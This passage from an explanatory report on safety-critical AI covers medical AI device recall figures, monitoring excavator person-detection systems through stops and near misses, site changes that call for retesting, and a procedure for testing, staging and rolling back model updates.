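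The 43% is a share of recalls, not devices. About 3.4% of the devices had a first recall within a year. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number and a device separately, so one fault that affected ten products could count as ten recalls. Many of the devices were also fairly new and had little time for later recalls, which raises the first-year share. The figure for all 510(k) devices, about half as high, comes from devices authorised between 2008 and 2017.

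Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, but 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which may be unrelated to AI. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 4.7. This association may not be causal, and Lee and colleagues could classify devices only from public summaries. They also left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so the count misses some corrected faults. Even with these limits, it is sensible for hospitals to monitor a new device most closely in its first year.

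### Stops, near misses and site changes

An excavator produces far more events to learn from than an operating theatre. For every automatic stop, the system can save the preceding 20 seconds of video. A reviewer then notes whether anyone was in the danger zone and, if so, why, and whether the machine stopped in time. The contractor should track stops per hour of movement, because a busy week will produce more stops.

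If stops fall from 12 to 4 per 100 hours, the barriers may be working better, or mud may be covering the lens. A daily check can show which. While the machine is unable to move, a worker walks to a marked point and the operator confirms that the system sends a stop signal.

Near misses deserve the same investigation as injuries. Nobody was hurt when the two mine trucks drove off as operators went to board them, but the incident exposed confusion about the trucks' modes that could have killed someone. Makers should collect near-miss footage from all their customers, for the same reason hospitals should pool their data on leaks.

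Some changes on site should trigger a new test even if the software is unchanged:

| Change | Possible effect | What to test or review |
|---|---|---|
| Larger bucket or new attachment | It blocks part of the camera's view | The detection zone around the machine |
| Shorter winter days | More work in poor light | Detection at dusk and after dark |
| New crew with different clothing | The detector may have relied on the old vests | Volunteers in the new clothing |
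| Digging gives way to lifting | Workers have to stand at the load | The hazard analysis and the stop's settings |
| A fence comes down beside a footpath | More people enter, including children | The entry rate, and detection of child-sized dummies |

### A procedure for updates

The 2023 TruDi recall shows that a software change can introduce a fault that appears only with one instrument. Before installing an update, the team should classify it by what it could affect:

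| Change | Example for the stoma AI | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| Display | A new layout for the predicted risk | Surgeons read it correctly in simulated cases |
| Recalibration | A new offset and slope | Calibration and miss rate on later local patients |
| Retraining or new inputs | The model now uses blood loss | The full test plan, including subgroups and silent running |
| Intended use | Predictions for colon operations | A new hazard analysis, validation and safety case |

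*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a paper on diabetic kidney disease, recommends correcting drift by first adjusting the model's offset and slope, and retraining part or all of it only if necessary. If a regulator has agreed a change control plan, the team also has to check that any update falls within it.

The team then runs the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose the old version misses 24 of 100 leaks and the new one misses 20. The new version finds 12 leaks that the old one missed, but misses 8 that the old one found. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about half the time. A team that tried ten retrained versions and kept the best would probably see such a gap even if none of them were better. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes an acceptance gate to block such false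 improvements. A simple safeguard is to choose the version on one set of cases and confirm the result on another set that nobody has used.

After the tests, the update goes to a few users first. The stoma AI's new version can run silently beside the old one at one hospital, then go live there before other hospitals get it. An excavator maker can start with machines that work behind barriers. If a fault affects one operation in 100, it has a 63% chance of appearing in the first 100 operations and a 95% chance of appearing in the first 300. A stage that lasts only a week may therefore reveal very little.

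Finally, the team needs a way to return to the old version after an update. It should keep that version and its settings ready to run, name the person who can restore it, and rehearse switching back before releasing the update. The team also has to test the old version with current data, because it may no longer be compatible if, for example, the laboratory has since changed its units.

Restoring the old version does not help patients whose surgeons have already acted on a faulty prediction, so the hospital should use its version records to find those patients. If a patient went without a stoma because the predicted risk of a leak was too low, staff can watch more closely for signs of a leak and treat it sooner.
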